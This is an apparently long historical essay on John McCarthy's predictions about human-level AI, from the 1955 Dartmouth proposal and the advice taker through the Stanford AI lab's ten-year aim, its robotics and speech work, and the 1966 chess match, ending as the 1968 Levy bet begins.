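# John McCarthy's forecasts of human-level AI, from the 1960s to 2011

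## McCarthy and the goal of human-level AI, 1955 to 1962

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence. He invented the programming language Lisp, made some of the first proposals for time-sharing (a way for several people to use one computer at once) and founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Nilsson (2012) traces McCarthy's interest in thinking machines to a Caltech symposium on the brain and behaviour that he heard in September 1948, when he was 21 and starting graduate work in mathematics. Over the next six decades, his statements about when, or whether, machines would become as intelligent as people ranged from a reported ten-year aim in 1963 to an answer, in his later years, of between 5 and 500 years.

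### What McCarthy meant by human-level AI

McCarthy came to call the goal "human-level AI". McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for lay readers, that the ultimate aim is to make programs that can "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". This standard concerns what a machine can do, whether or not it works like a brain. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pretend to be human to a knowledgeable observer. McCarthy agreed that a machine that passed this test should count, but he did not think passing was necessary, because an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one.

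Excelling at one task is not enough for human-level AI. In 2006, McCarthy observed in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that chess programs do not know that they are chess programs. They work with chess positions and have no general knowledge of the world in which people play chess.

McCarthy regarded human-level AI as the original goal of the whole field. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) wrote that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal", and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals began only in the 1970s. This is one participant's view, half a century later. His papers from the 1950s support it in his own case, though they use different wording. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), he wrote of "intelligence of human order" and gave as the ultimate objective programs that learn from experience as effectively as humans do.

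### Aims, forecasts, ranges and conditions

McCarthy's statements about the future of AI are of four kinds, which call for different tests.

- An aim is something a person is trying to bring about. The 1958 objective of programs that learn as well as humans is an aim, and it has no date. People can miss an aim without having predicted anything false.
- A dated forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain time. Once the time has passed, anyone can check it.
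- A range gives an earliest and a latest time. In the 2004 slides McCarthy answered the question of when human-level AI would come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He attached no probabilities, so the answer is wrong only if the event falls outside the two limits.
- An estimate that depends on a condition says what must happen first. In 2007 McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict the date. The test here is whether the condition was the right one.

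Statements often mix aims with forecasts. An aim with a deadline is close to a forecast, because people seldom attempt something they think is impossible in the time allowed. But a researcher may reasonably start a ten-year project while giving it only a small chance of success, so readers can't infer what the researcher expected from the deadline alone.

### The Dartmouth summer

In August 1955 McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories joined him in the application, which gave "artificial intelligence" its name. McCarthy had recently edited a volume of papers on automata with Shannon, and few of the contributors had dealt with making machines behave intelligently.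 He recalled that this time he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" and state that aim openly.

The application rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, listed seven parts of the problem, among them the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. They thought that "a significant advance" was possible on one or more of them "if a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer". In their view, the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers, and limited machine speed and memory were a lesser obstacle.

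This was a dated, conditional forecast of progress on parts of the problem. The four did not promise a human-level machine by the end of the summer, or by any other date. In his section of the proposal, Rochester described two ways of getting originality out of a machine, copying the brain and writing programs for some class of problems that demand originality. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he could not tell which would be quicker "nor how many years or generations it would take".

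In his own section, McCarthy argued that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would never produce very complicated behaviour, and that people handle complicated matters by forming conjectures in language and testing them. He thought English suited this better than the formal languages of the time because arguments in it can be short and its users can refer to themselves and comment on their own progress. He proposed to construct an artificial language that shared these properties and also had notions such as physical object and event. He hoped this language would make it possible to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks. He planned to work on this during the coming year and the summer itself, but did not say when he expected to have such a machine.

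Minsky wrote a bolder sentence in the proposal that is sometimes attributed to McCarthy. Hertog (2026), in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, quotes McCarthy as hoping to have a model of an intelligent machine close to the programming stage by summer 1956. The sentence closes Minsky's section of the proposal and refers to a learning machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting.

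The workshop did not go as planned. The proposers had estimated the cost at $13,500, and the foundation gave about half of what they asked for. In a 1987 draft, *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy blamed the timing of the funding, which came through in December, when most of the people he wanted already had firm plans for the summer. Some never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. In 2006 he gave more weight to the participants' own research agendas, saying they "weren't much deflected from them". Both accounts are recollections, and he wrote the earlier one without consulting documents, but they agree that there was no real joint work.

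Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stayed only a few days but had the most to show of the visitors. They presented the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems in propositional logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. "Minsky and I had theories," McCarthy wrote. His ideas about expressing everyday knowledge in mathematical logic were still, by his own account, too ill-formed to present, so the language he had hoped to devise was not ready.

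The summer produced no final report, but some useful work followed. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should attempt only statements that are true in a diagram, which would spare it many hopeless searches. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working program by 1959. McCarthy learned from Newell and Simon how to store symbols in lists, but he disliked the programming language they used for it and developed Lisp in 1958. He thought the summer's most important product was the idea of AI as a branch of science with its own name.

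The proposers had predicted an advance if a selected group worked together. The group never did, so strictly speaking the forecast was not tested, but McCarthy did not defend it on that ground. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he explained that he had heard of summer workshops on defence problems and thought that a lot of smart people could make substantial progress on AI in the same way. This, he said, "turned out to be very much over optimistic". He admitted in 2006 that he had also hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, which was more than the proposal promised. Ray Solomonoff, who attended, similarly thought McCarthy had expected the group to "get something really going" by the end, according to an interview that Hertog quotes.

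### The advice taker

McCarthy could not present his ideas on logic until two years later, in December 1958, at a conference in Teddington, England. The proceedings came out in London in 1959. He later described the paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, as probably the first on logical AI, the approach in which a machine stores its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and draws conclusions from them. In the oral history he called his ideas on logic the first he had about AI that he remained confident in.

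The paper describes a program that did not yet exist, the "advice taker". Earlier programs such as the Logic Theory Machine worked on logical formulas, but their programmers had hard-coded the methods for choosing what to do. McCarthy wanted to express these methods as sentences that the program could reason with. A user could then improve its behaviour by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. By his definition, a program has common sense if, without prompting, it works out a wide enough range of the "immediate consequences" of its existing knowledge and of anything it is told.

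His example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has some facts about places: the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. In McCarthy's notation the first of these is at(I, desk). It also has two facts about travel, that a person can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county, and a few general rules. The goal is one more sentence, want(at(I, airport)). The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

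1. The man is at the desk, and both the desk and the car are at home, where walking is possible. So he can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If he does that, he will be at the car.
3. From the car he can drive from home to the airport, because both places are in the county.
4. If he does that, he will be at the airport.
5. The two actions therefore make a plan that leads from the desk to the airport.
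6. The man wants to be at the airport, so the program should carry out the first step of the plan.

The conclusion is the command do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the program executes even though nobody has written a procedure for getting to airports. To have the program consider buses as well, the user would add some sentences about buses.

The full argument has 17 premises. McCarthy held that a machine as good as a human at finding its way around would already have all of them in memory except the goal and the man's present position. Retrieving the right ones was harder. He suggested that the program file its facts under the goals they help with. It would look first under the goal of being at the airport, then under the more general goal of being at some place, and then under wanting anything at all. He admitted that this answer was incomplete, and he had not settled how to write down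 all the rules it would require.

The paper's remarks on learning connect it to human-level AI. Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but no existing or proposed program could have discovered a general principle of the game, such as the one players call the opposition. McCarthy thought that a program could learn such a principle only if someone could also tell it the principle in a fairly simple way, so he planned to start with programs that could be told things and work on learning afterwards. He wrote, "It may not be realized how far we are presently from this objective," and gave no date for reaching it.

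In the discussion, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. Some of his objections were to details, such as that the example ignored time and that a taxi might be cheaper. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that matter to the problem, and he did not believe any program could do this for every problem. He said that making even the airport argument sound would raise its complexity by many orders of magnitude. He had few objections to the general programme, but he called any claim to be well on the way towards carrying it out "a gross exaggeration".

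McCarthy replied that the example was a device for thinking about kinds of reasoning, and agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he argued that the small example already contained the conceptual problems, and that solving them would make it easy to increase the complexity.

That disagreement matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. If McCarthy was right, a few good ideas about small examples could bring the goal much closer, perhaps quickly, whereas Bar-Hillel's view implied that success on such examples would give researchers little idea of how much work remained. The record of logical AI favours Bar-Hillel on the difficulty. Almost fifty years later, McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that the problem of representing common sense knowledge, in logic or in any other way, was still unsolved or at best partly solved.

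### From MIT to Stanford

McCarthy moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a fellowship in 1957, before the Teddington conference, and stayed on as a faculty member. In 1958 he and Minsky decided they wanted an AI project. When they happened to meet Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, in the corridor, they asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students whom he had promised to support but had no work for. McCarthy had expected to design the advice taker with Minsky, but their approaches diverged, and in a 1996 note he called that expectation "wishful thinking".

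McCarthy spent much of his effort at MIT on Lisp and time-sharing, both for the sake of AI. Time-sharing would let a researcher at a terminal watch a program run, think about what it had done and change it immediately. McCarthy led a study which recommended that MIT's next computer be time-shared, but his cost estimate alarmed the institute, and it delayed. It first asked for a market study, which McCarthy compared to asking ditch diggers whether steam shovels were a good idea.

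While MIT hesitated, George Forsythe of Stanford telephoned McCarthy to offer him a job. McCarthy said he would come only as a full professor. He thought this would end the conversation, since MIT had only just made him an associate professor, but Forsythe arranged the appointment. Nilsson quotes McCarthy as saying that he moved largely because he preferred mild winters. McCarthy arrived in the autumn of 1962 and joined the computer science division of the mathematics department.

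McCarthy moved to Stanford before he learned that J. C. R. Licklider wanted him to run a large time-sharing project at MIT. McCarthy had won Licklider over to time-sharing while both worked with the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and Licklider had since gone to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. Licklider was surprised to find him gone, and McCarthy asked him for money to do AI research at Stanford instead.

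## The ten-year aim of the Stanford project, 1963

In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy recalled that Licklider was at first "sort of mad at me" about the request and objected that the two of them had been too close at Bolt Beranek and Newman. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider never did, but he eventually gave McCarthy a small contract.

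ARPA's funding began on 15 June 1963 and supported six people, according to *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973), a report on the work ARPA had paid for. McCarthy thought he had spent the money on graduate students, undergraduates and perhaps one programmer. He asked no other agency for AI funding. He went to Washington as seldom as he could and preferred to "get the money by mail order".

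McCarthy's first computer at Stanford was a PDP-1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation "essentially gave" him in its smallest configuration. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wanted to use it for computer-aided teaching, and he and McCarthy got a large grant, from the National Science Foundation as McCarthy remembered it, to enlarge the machine and add time-sharing. The machine was still weak, and *SAIL Away* (Earnest, 1995) describes how users sent any long calculation through a shared disk to an IBM 7090 in the university's computation centre, which ran it in the ordinary queue and returned the results.

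### Why McCarthy wanted a larger computer

McCarthy soon decided that the PDP-1 was too small. A program like the advice taker has to store many sentences about the world, and he expected to need a large memory for a big Lisp system as soon as his theory was ready to program. He estimated that a suitable computer would cost about as much as employing one person for 30 years, which a six-person project could hardly justify. He said that one reason for setting up a large project was to get a large computer.

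In the same interview, 26 years after the contract began, he admitted that the theory had taken longer than he expected. His ideas were mainly theoretical, and he "always was expecting" them to immediately reach the point where he would want a computer to run them. "But I'm a theorist to this very day," he said.

His other reason for a large project was robotics. Many researchers in the 1950s treated pattern recognition as checking for a combination of simple features, which gave a yes or no answer. McCarthy thought this was too little for a machine that had to act, and his slogan was "Description, not mere discrimination." A robot can't pick up an object just by knowing what kind of object it is; it needs to know the object's layout and parts.

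McCarthy believed he had applied for the larger machine, a PDP-6, only after Ivan Sutherland replaced Licklider at ARPA. In a June 1965 university memo, *NASA proposal for McCarthy and Lederberg*, Langle (1965) told a Stanford dean that McCarthy had submitted the proposal to ARPA on 1 March and that an ARPA officer had promised $1.5 million for it. The project had grown to 15 people by the start of 1965.

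Sutherland also found the project an administrator. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. “Les” Earnest* (2013), Earnest recalled that Sutherland had tried to recruit him to ARPA. Earnest was then working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and replied that he wanted to get as far from the Pentagon as possible, so Sutherland sent him to Stanford. He arrived in late 1965 and took over the project's management, which McCarthy disliked. By mid-1973 the project had spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money, about a quarter of it on computers and related equipment.

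### Four founding dates

Accounts of the laboratory give its founding as 1962, 1963, 1965 or 1966. Something happened in each of those years.

- In 1962 McCarthy came to Stanford and started an AI project. Earnest counts from this year in *SAIL Away*.
- In 1963 ARPA began to pay for it. SAILDART, an online archive of the laboratory's computer files, dates the start of the project to 15 June, when it had rooms in Polya Hall on the campus. Archivists also use 1963 in Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records*.
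- In 1965 Stanford formed its computer science department and ARPA agreed to pay for a much larger project. This is the year in which McCarthy becomes head of the laboratory in Stanford University's *A timeline of AI at Stanford*.
- In 1966 the project moved to the D.C. Power Laboratory, an unfinished building in the foothills about five miles from the campus, and the PDP-6 arrived there in June. On a personal website, Earnest (2017) dates the laboratory from 1966 to 1980 and treats McCarthy's earlier project as its forerunner.

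The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project gradually became known as the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. McCarthy recalled that he "just sort of announced the artificial intelligence laboratory, appointed myself director", without much cooperation from his department, but he did not say when. In March 1971, *Project Technical Report* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1971) still used the older name when describing the project's work. Two years later, Earnest wrote of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory "as it is now called".

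Both people who reported the ten-year aim dated it to 1963. Ten years from the start of the contract was June 1973.

### Moravec and Markoff

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ...". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the remark, which Moravec published 25 years after the project started, as an example of the field's early optimism.

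Moravec had not seen the founding. He came to the laboratory as a graduate student and took over its robot cart after another student, Rod Schmidt, had finished a doctorate on it. But he knew McCarthy and had argued with him about how far away intelligent machines were. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled that in 1978, when he was finishing his thesis there on a robot that could see, McCarthy held that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec disagreed, because his own programs needed hours to fully match the views from two cameras, and people do far more than that in a tenth of a second.

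This gave Moravec good opportunities to hear about McCarthy's original hopes from McCarthy himself or from older members of the laboratory. It also gave him a side in the argument. He thought McCarthy had underestimated the computing power required, so he might well have remembered the ten-year goal as firmer than it was. However, he called the goal plausible for its time, which suggests he was not trying to make his former teacher look foolish.

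The other report is *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, an essay John Markoff wrote for the *New York Times* in December 2009, 46 years after the contract began. He wrote it after a two-day reunion at Stanford of more than 200 of the laboratory's early members. According to Markoff, McCarthy's initial proposal to ARPA "envisioned that building a thinking machine would take about a decade".

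Markoff's version is more specific because it places the ten-year aim in a particular document. But he did not quote from the proposal or say whether he had seen it. He could have heard the story from McCarthy, who was at the reunion, aged 82, or from one of the many people there who had worked for McCarthy in the 1960s. He could also have read it in *Mind Children*, by then in print for 21 years, in which case both accounts come from a single witness.

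Moravec described a goal, while Markoff described how long the work would take, which is closer to a forecast. Neither quoted McCarthy, so "fully intelligent machine" and "thinking machine" may both be paraphrases. "Thinking machine" could also mean much less than human-level AI, since by the late 1950s some researchers were already using the term for programs that proved theorems.

### The Heathkit

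McCarthy later recalled promising a narrower goal with a shorter deadline. In a March 1989 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he told William Aspray that his first proposal had the project "assembling a Heathkit in a couple of years". He did not mention a ten-year aim, but Aspray was asking about ARPA's funding, not forecasts.

A Heathkit was a mail-order electronics kit. The buyer received components and a manual, and built a radio, an amplifier or a test instrument at home. McCarthy noted that the kits of that time required point-to-point wiring, in which the builder connects the components with separate wires and solders each joint by hand. A patient amateur could do this work over a few evenings.

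The job would have been very hard for a robot. The robot would have had to find one small component among many, lying at any angle and perhaps half hidden, and then work out where the component's wires left its body and which way they pointed. It would also have had to see the terminal for each wire, on a chassis whose appearance changed with every part the robot added. McCarthy said that pattern recognition left out this kind of description.

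The robot would also have to plan, because a large component fitted too early can block access to the terminals behind it. Even a single movement takes some foresight, as the laboratory learned once it had an arm. Earnest reported in 1973 that an arm that picks up an object without regard to where the object has to go may have to put it down and grasp it again. Giving the robot the order of assembly from the printed manual would have removed part of the difficulty, but McCarthy did not say whether he had meant to do that.

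The robot would also need to handle wire, which bends when pushed, so the position of one end does not determine the position of the other. To solder a joint, the robot would need to thread the wire through a terminal, hold it still, apply the hot iron and solder, and remove the iron before the heat damaged the component. It would also need to check each joint, since one bad connection could stop the finished radio from working.

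McCarthy had expected to buy the arms. Laboratories already used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and he assumed that a computer could drive one. He hadn't realised that the rapid progress in such arms during the Second World War had stopped when the war ended. The project's first arm, acquired in 1966, was an artificial limb from a hospital, and Earnest said it had major mechanical shortcomings. By 1973 the laboratory's best assembly work was putting together a car's water pump, with the tools in fixed places and a feeder to supply the screws. In 1989 McCarthy said that nobody had yet built a robot to do the wiring and soldering.

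It is not certain which proposal McCarthy had in mind. "My first proposal" should mean the one that Licklider accepted in 1963, but he mentioned the Heathkit while explaining why he wanted a large project, and Earnest's history dates the decision to expand, "especially in the area of hand-eye research", to 1965. Two years from 1963 would have ended before the project owned an arm, while two years from 1965 would have ended at about the time the laboratory had a simple system that could find blocks on a table and sort them into stacks by size.

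McCarthy explained the mistake: "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see." Bar-Hillel had warned him in 1958 that a tidy example hides most of the work. At least five years later, McCarthy was still willing to give a short, definite date for a hard task, the Heathkit, in a document meant for a sponsor. This makes it easier to believe that he also gave a ten-year date for a thinking machine, but it is not evidence that he did.

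### The search for the proposal

The text of the 1963 proposal would settle most of this, but searches of the SAILDART archive, the Defense Technical Information Center and Stanford's online collections did not find it. SAILDART was unlikely to have it, because its backup tapes begin in 1972. A paper copy may survive. McCarthy was fairly sure in 1989 that Stanford had kept all his old proposals, though he thought finding them would be "a fairly substantial undertaking". Aspray was less hopeful about ARPA, whose computing office had only 56 cartons of records covering 25 years.

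*Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, 1965) is the earliest proposal found. It dates from March 1965, and Stanford's library catalogues it among the papers of McCarthy's colleague Edward Feigenbaum. The catalogue entry contains nothing about deadlines.

A surviving project memo from between the two proposals shows how ambitious McCarthy was at the time. *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (McCarthy, 1964), dated 15 June 1964, exactly a year after the ARPA money started, described how a computer might run a Mars explorer called the Beagle. The project then had a handful of students and a PDP-1. Exploring Mars is a single task, though, and a machine could do it without anything like human-level intelligence.

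A later proposal by McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (1969), contains a direct statement about timing. In it, they asked ARPA in June 1969 for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months from January 1970. An introduction by the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, which survives separately, evidently belongs to this proposal, since it cites work from 1969 and sets targets for 1971. The introduction defines the ultimate goal as an understanding of perception and thought that would let a computer "perceive, understand and act in ways now only possible for humans".

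The document gives no date for the goal. It states that "no one can say how long it will take" to reach the understanding needed to duplicate human intellectual performance, "because there are fundamental discoveries yet to be made". It later calls a full solution "unpredictably far off", but argues that practical applications are already worth developing. McCarthy may not have drafted these sentences himself, but as principal investigator he sent them to ARPA in his own name. ARPA was paying for the work, and the supposed decade was then six years old.

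The writers did give a date for a smaller goal. They hoped that by 1971 the laboratory's camera and arm would be building "fairly complex constructions (castles) out of simple blocks", using only blocks with flat faces and no hollows. This was a modest task compared with soldering a radio. They acknowledged that the robotics work had gone more slowly than they had expected when the project started. They blamed the difficulty and cost of getting a time-shared computer that could also control equipment in real time, and the years it had taken to gather good computer scientists whose main interest was vision. Money and patience can solve both problems, but they may not produce the missing discoveries that the writers gave as their reason for having no date for the ultimate goal.

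### Forecast, working goal or sponsor's summary

No statement from the time has come to light in which McCarthy said he expected to succeed by 1973, so it is hard to call the ten-year aim a forecast. Other people in the field did put such expectations in writing, and Muehlhauser traced many of them to their sources. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. Muehlhauser's impression is that some of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. A ten-year forecast would have been bold by comparison, but not absurd.

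Muehlhauser also found a reason to be careful with secondhand dates. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and a colleague at the Stanford Research Institute who had spent time with the reporter complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Moravec and Markoff are much more reliable sources than that reporter, but the episode shows how easily one of the field's founders could be credited with a short deadline he may not have given.

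It is also possible that McCarthy gave the ten-year figure to win the contract, or that ARPA used it as shorthand for what it was funding. But Licklider had no need of a firm date and probably would not have believed one, because he thought the timing was very uncertain. In a 1960 paper, he had reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership first, for a period that he put at 15 years and then said "may be 10 or 500".

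ARPA would not have held McCarthy to the ten-year aim either. He recalled that researchers sent in a detailed proposal, but that the contract's statement of work was always very short. ARPA never gave him all the money he asked for, and it never tried to influence how he used what it gave. In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of AI, Skinner (2012) regards this freedom as the essential part of ARPA's contribution to the field. Any mention of a decade in the proposal would therefore have expressed a hope, with no penalty for missing it. No surviving ARPA document is known to repeat the ten-year figure.

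Moravec called the aim a goal, and that description fits the record best. The project's leaders wrote down a human-level goal in 1969, and Earnest repeated it almost word for word in July 1973. McCarthy had been pursuing something similar since 1955. The ten-year figure comes only from memory. McCarthy quite likely talked in the early 1960s of reaching that goal in about a decade, since he was setting dates for lesser goals and kept expecting his theory to be ready soon. Nobody recorded whether he thought success by then was probable or merely worth attempting.

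The ten-year plan could have been serious even though the first contract was small. Six people would be far too few to build an intelligent machine if the work were mostly engineering, but McCarthy thought at the time that AI lacked ideas, which a few good people might supply. He had asked for only ten people at Dartmouth.

Earnest's report came out in July 1973, a month after the ten years ended. In its introduction he described the ultimate goal and the project's growth from 6 people to 128, but did not mention a deadline. This is weak evidence that there was no deadline, because a laboratory reporting to its sponsor has little reason to bring up a missed target, and Earnest had not been there in 1963. But he had spent more than seven years running the project and helping to write its proposals. If the first proposal had promised ARPA a thinking machine by the summer of 1973, he either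 did not know or chose to leave it out.

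## The laboratory's first decade and the chess bet of 1968

By June 1973, ten years after ARPA began funding the project, SAIL had programs that could recognise spoken words, stack blocks, assemble a water pump and steer a cart along a white line. Each did one kind of job under conditions its programmers had arranged. The laboratory had no robot that could assemble an electronic kit, and nothing close to a fully intelligent machine.

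### Speech

Raj Reddy, a student of McCarthy's, began his work on speech recognition with single vowels in 1964. By 1966 he had a program that could divide connected phrases into approximate phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, for one cooperative speaker. In *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, a thesis that Reddy supervised, Vicens (1969) described a later program and measured how well it worked.

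Every hundredth of a second, the program measured the strength of the sound in two or three frequency bands and how often the waveform crossed zero. It grouped similar measurements into segments, gave each segment a rough label, such as a type of vowel, and compared the result with the words it had stored during training. After one round of training by a single speaker, it recognised over 92% of a list of 54 words. With a list of 561 words and short sentences, it recognised about 92% after three rounds, but took 16 or 17 seconds on each. When ten people recorded the 54 words, accuracy was 90% at best.

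The program could decode a whole sentence, three or four seconds long, in 10 to 15 seconds if the speaker kept to a small artificial language. The language's grammar reduced the number of words the program had to choose between at each point. Vicens used one such language to give spoken orders to the laboratory's camera and arm, and another to work a desk calculator by voice. The system was far from able to handle ordinary conversation. Reddy left for Carnegie-Mellon University in 1970, and Arthur Samuel took over the speech work, using the learning method from his checkers program. In 1973 his group was still working on how to divide speech into sounds.

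### Blocks and a water pump

The block-sorting system of 1967 used a television camera to find the blocks. The first program to check the arm's work by camera detected only the outer edges of the blocks, and the arm had to move its hand out of view before each check. By 1972 a better program also detected the inner edges and located the hand by marks on it, but it still worked only with flat-faced objects. Between 1967 and 1972, the laboratory had its system solve Instant Insanity, a puzzle of stacking four coloured cubes so that no colour appears twice on any side of the stack.

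The water pump was a more realistic task. Bolles and Paul (1973), in *The Use of Sensory Feedback in a Programmable Assembly System*, described how the arm put together a racing water pump for a Model T Ford from a base, a gasket, a top and six screws:

1. The camera located the base, and the hand felt for the exact place to grip it.
2. The arm pushed the base against two fixed blocks to straighten it and put two guide pins into the screw holes.
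3. The arm lowered the gasket over the pins, and the camera checked that it lay correctly.
4. The arm put on the top, drove in two screws, took out the pins and drove in the other four screws.
5. Finally, the arm turned the rotor to test that it moved freely.

The whole job took 5 minutes 32 seconds. Changing and refocusing the camera's lenses took a minute and a half, and analysing the pictures took only two seconds.

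The arm could position its hand only to within about a tenth of an inch, too coarse to put a pin reliably into a screw hole, so it searched for the hole by touch. It first pushed the pin down at the expected place. If the pin met resistance straight away, it had landed on the metal beside the hole, and the arm tried again 0.07 inches away, working outwards in a spiral. If the pin went in, the arm pushed further, to where the pin should have hit the bottom of the hole. If it met no resistance there, the pin had missed the pump altogether and the search continued.

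Bolles and Paul called the system one of the first successful attempts to use sensory feedback in realistic assembly, but a person had done all the planning. An operator moved the arm by hand to each position, typed a command to record it, and wrote instructions for the forces and the camera. Developing the task, including the tools and screw dispensers, took four or five months. Bolles and Paul estimated that if the equipment already existed, an equally complex task would take only a couple of days to program. The vision programs needed the pump to stand out from its background in colour or brightness and to be in a known part of the table. They also needed a detailed description of where its holes were. Bolles and Paul admitted that general methods for vision had progressed "much more slowly than originally expected".

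The pump's parts were all rigid, except perhaps the gasket, and the screws arrived one at a time in a known position. The arm did not have to bend wires, solder joints or pick components out of a pile, as it would have with the Heathkit. It could not have assembled a different pump until someone had taught it how.

### The cart

The cart's best-known result is from 1970, when a graduate researcher programmed it to follow a white line under controlled lighting at 0.8 miles an hour, about a quarter of walking pace. Markoff compared it with Stanley, a Stanford car that drove itself for 131 miles over mountain roads in 2005 at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. At the cart's speed, the journey would have taken almost a week. Following a line was also much easier than ordinary driving, since the cart's program did not need to recognise a road, a tree or another vehicle.

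Other people at the laboratory did study natural scenes. By 1973 one program could divide pictures of roads into regions and label them fairly well, using built-in knowledge of what such scenes usually contain. But it analyzed still pictures, and nobody had made it fast enough to steer a vehicle. Earnest recalled in Stanford University's obituary, *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, that he had put the cart together, that McCarthy had taken it over, and that the speed of the computers severely limited what it could do. His account supports Moravec's view, against McCarthy's, that existing machines were not powerful enough.

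### How far the laboratory had come

The assembly robot was late, but the laboratory was making visible progress toward it. In six years the laboratory had gone from sorting blocks to assembling a real machine part, and other laboratories were copying its arm. The remaining tasks, such as handling wire and finding parts in a jumble, were each hard but well defined.

Progress towards a fully intelligent machine is harder to measure. The laboratory's theorem prover came closest to McCarthy's own approach, and in 1972 one user, J. Morales, used it to prove and extend some newly announced results in group theory before their discoverers had written up their proofs. But a person had to state each problem in logic first. None of these programs could apply its knowledge to another's task, and none had the general stock of everyday facts that the advice taker was supposed to draw on. By 1973 McCarthy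 himself was saying that nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive. According to Markoff, many scientists had come to see the laboratory's effort as a failure by the mid-1980s, which is fair only if the effort is judged against the goal of a fully intelligent machine.

### The match with Moscow

McCarthy's most definite forecast of the decade was about chess. He told the Computer History Museum that he had started a chess program at MIT and that three students from his freshman programming course took it over. One of them, Alan Kotok, made it his senior thesis. McCarthy brought the program to Stanford and improved it a little.

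In 1965 McCarthy visited the Soviet Union, where a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow also had a chess program. The Moscow group challenged McCarthy to a match, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, but according to Earnest's obituary of McCarthy, he challenged them. The two programs played four games at once by telegraph, starting on 22 November 1966. Because both programs played endgames very badly, the teams agreed to call a game a draw if neither program had forced checkmate by move 40.

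Kotok's program considered only the moves that looked most promising: four for itself, three replies to each, two moves at each of the next two steps and then one at each of the next four. That made 48 lines of play, each eight moves deep, counting both sides' moves. The Soviet program examined every legal move but looked only three moves ahead in two of the games and five in the others.

The Soviet program drew both games in which it looked three moves ahead, though it had the better position in each. It won both games in which it looked five moves ahead, one of them in 19 moves, and so won the match 3–1. It ran on a weaker computer than Stanford's IBM 7090. Stanford's program lost mainly because its rule for picking promising moves often left out the good ones. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik said that the machine "threw out the baby with the bath water".

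According to Stanford University's obituary, McCarthy attributed the defeat more to Russian strength in chess than in computer science. This doesn't fit the results very well, because the Moscow group's knowledge of chess was the same in all four games and their program began to win when it searched deeper. Four games are a small sample, but they suggested that a program could play better by examining more positions than by choosing cleverly among them.

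### The bet with David Levy

David Levy was the chess champion of Scotland and taught programming to students at Glasgow University. In August 1968 he went to a machine intelligence workshop in Edinburgh, invited by Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh University's department for the subject. At a party one evening, McCarthy asked Levy for a game and lost. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy remembered him saying, "within ten years, I'm sure there'll be a computer program that can beat you".

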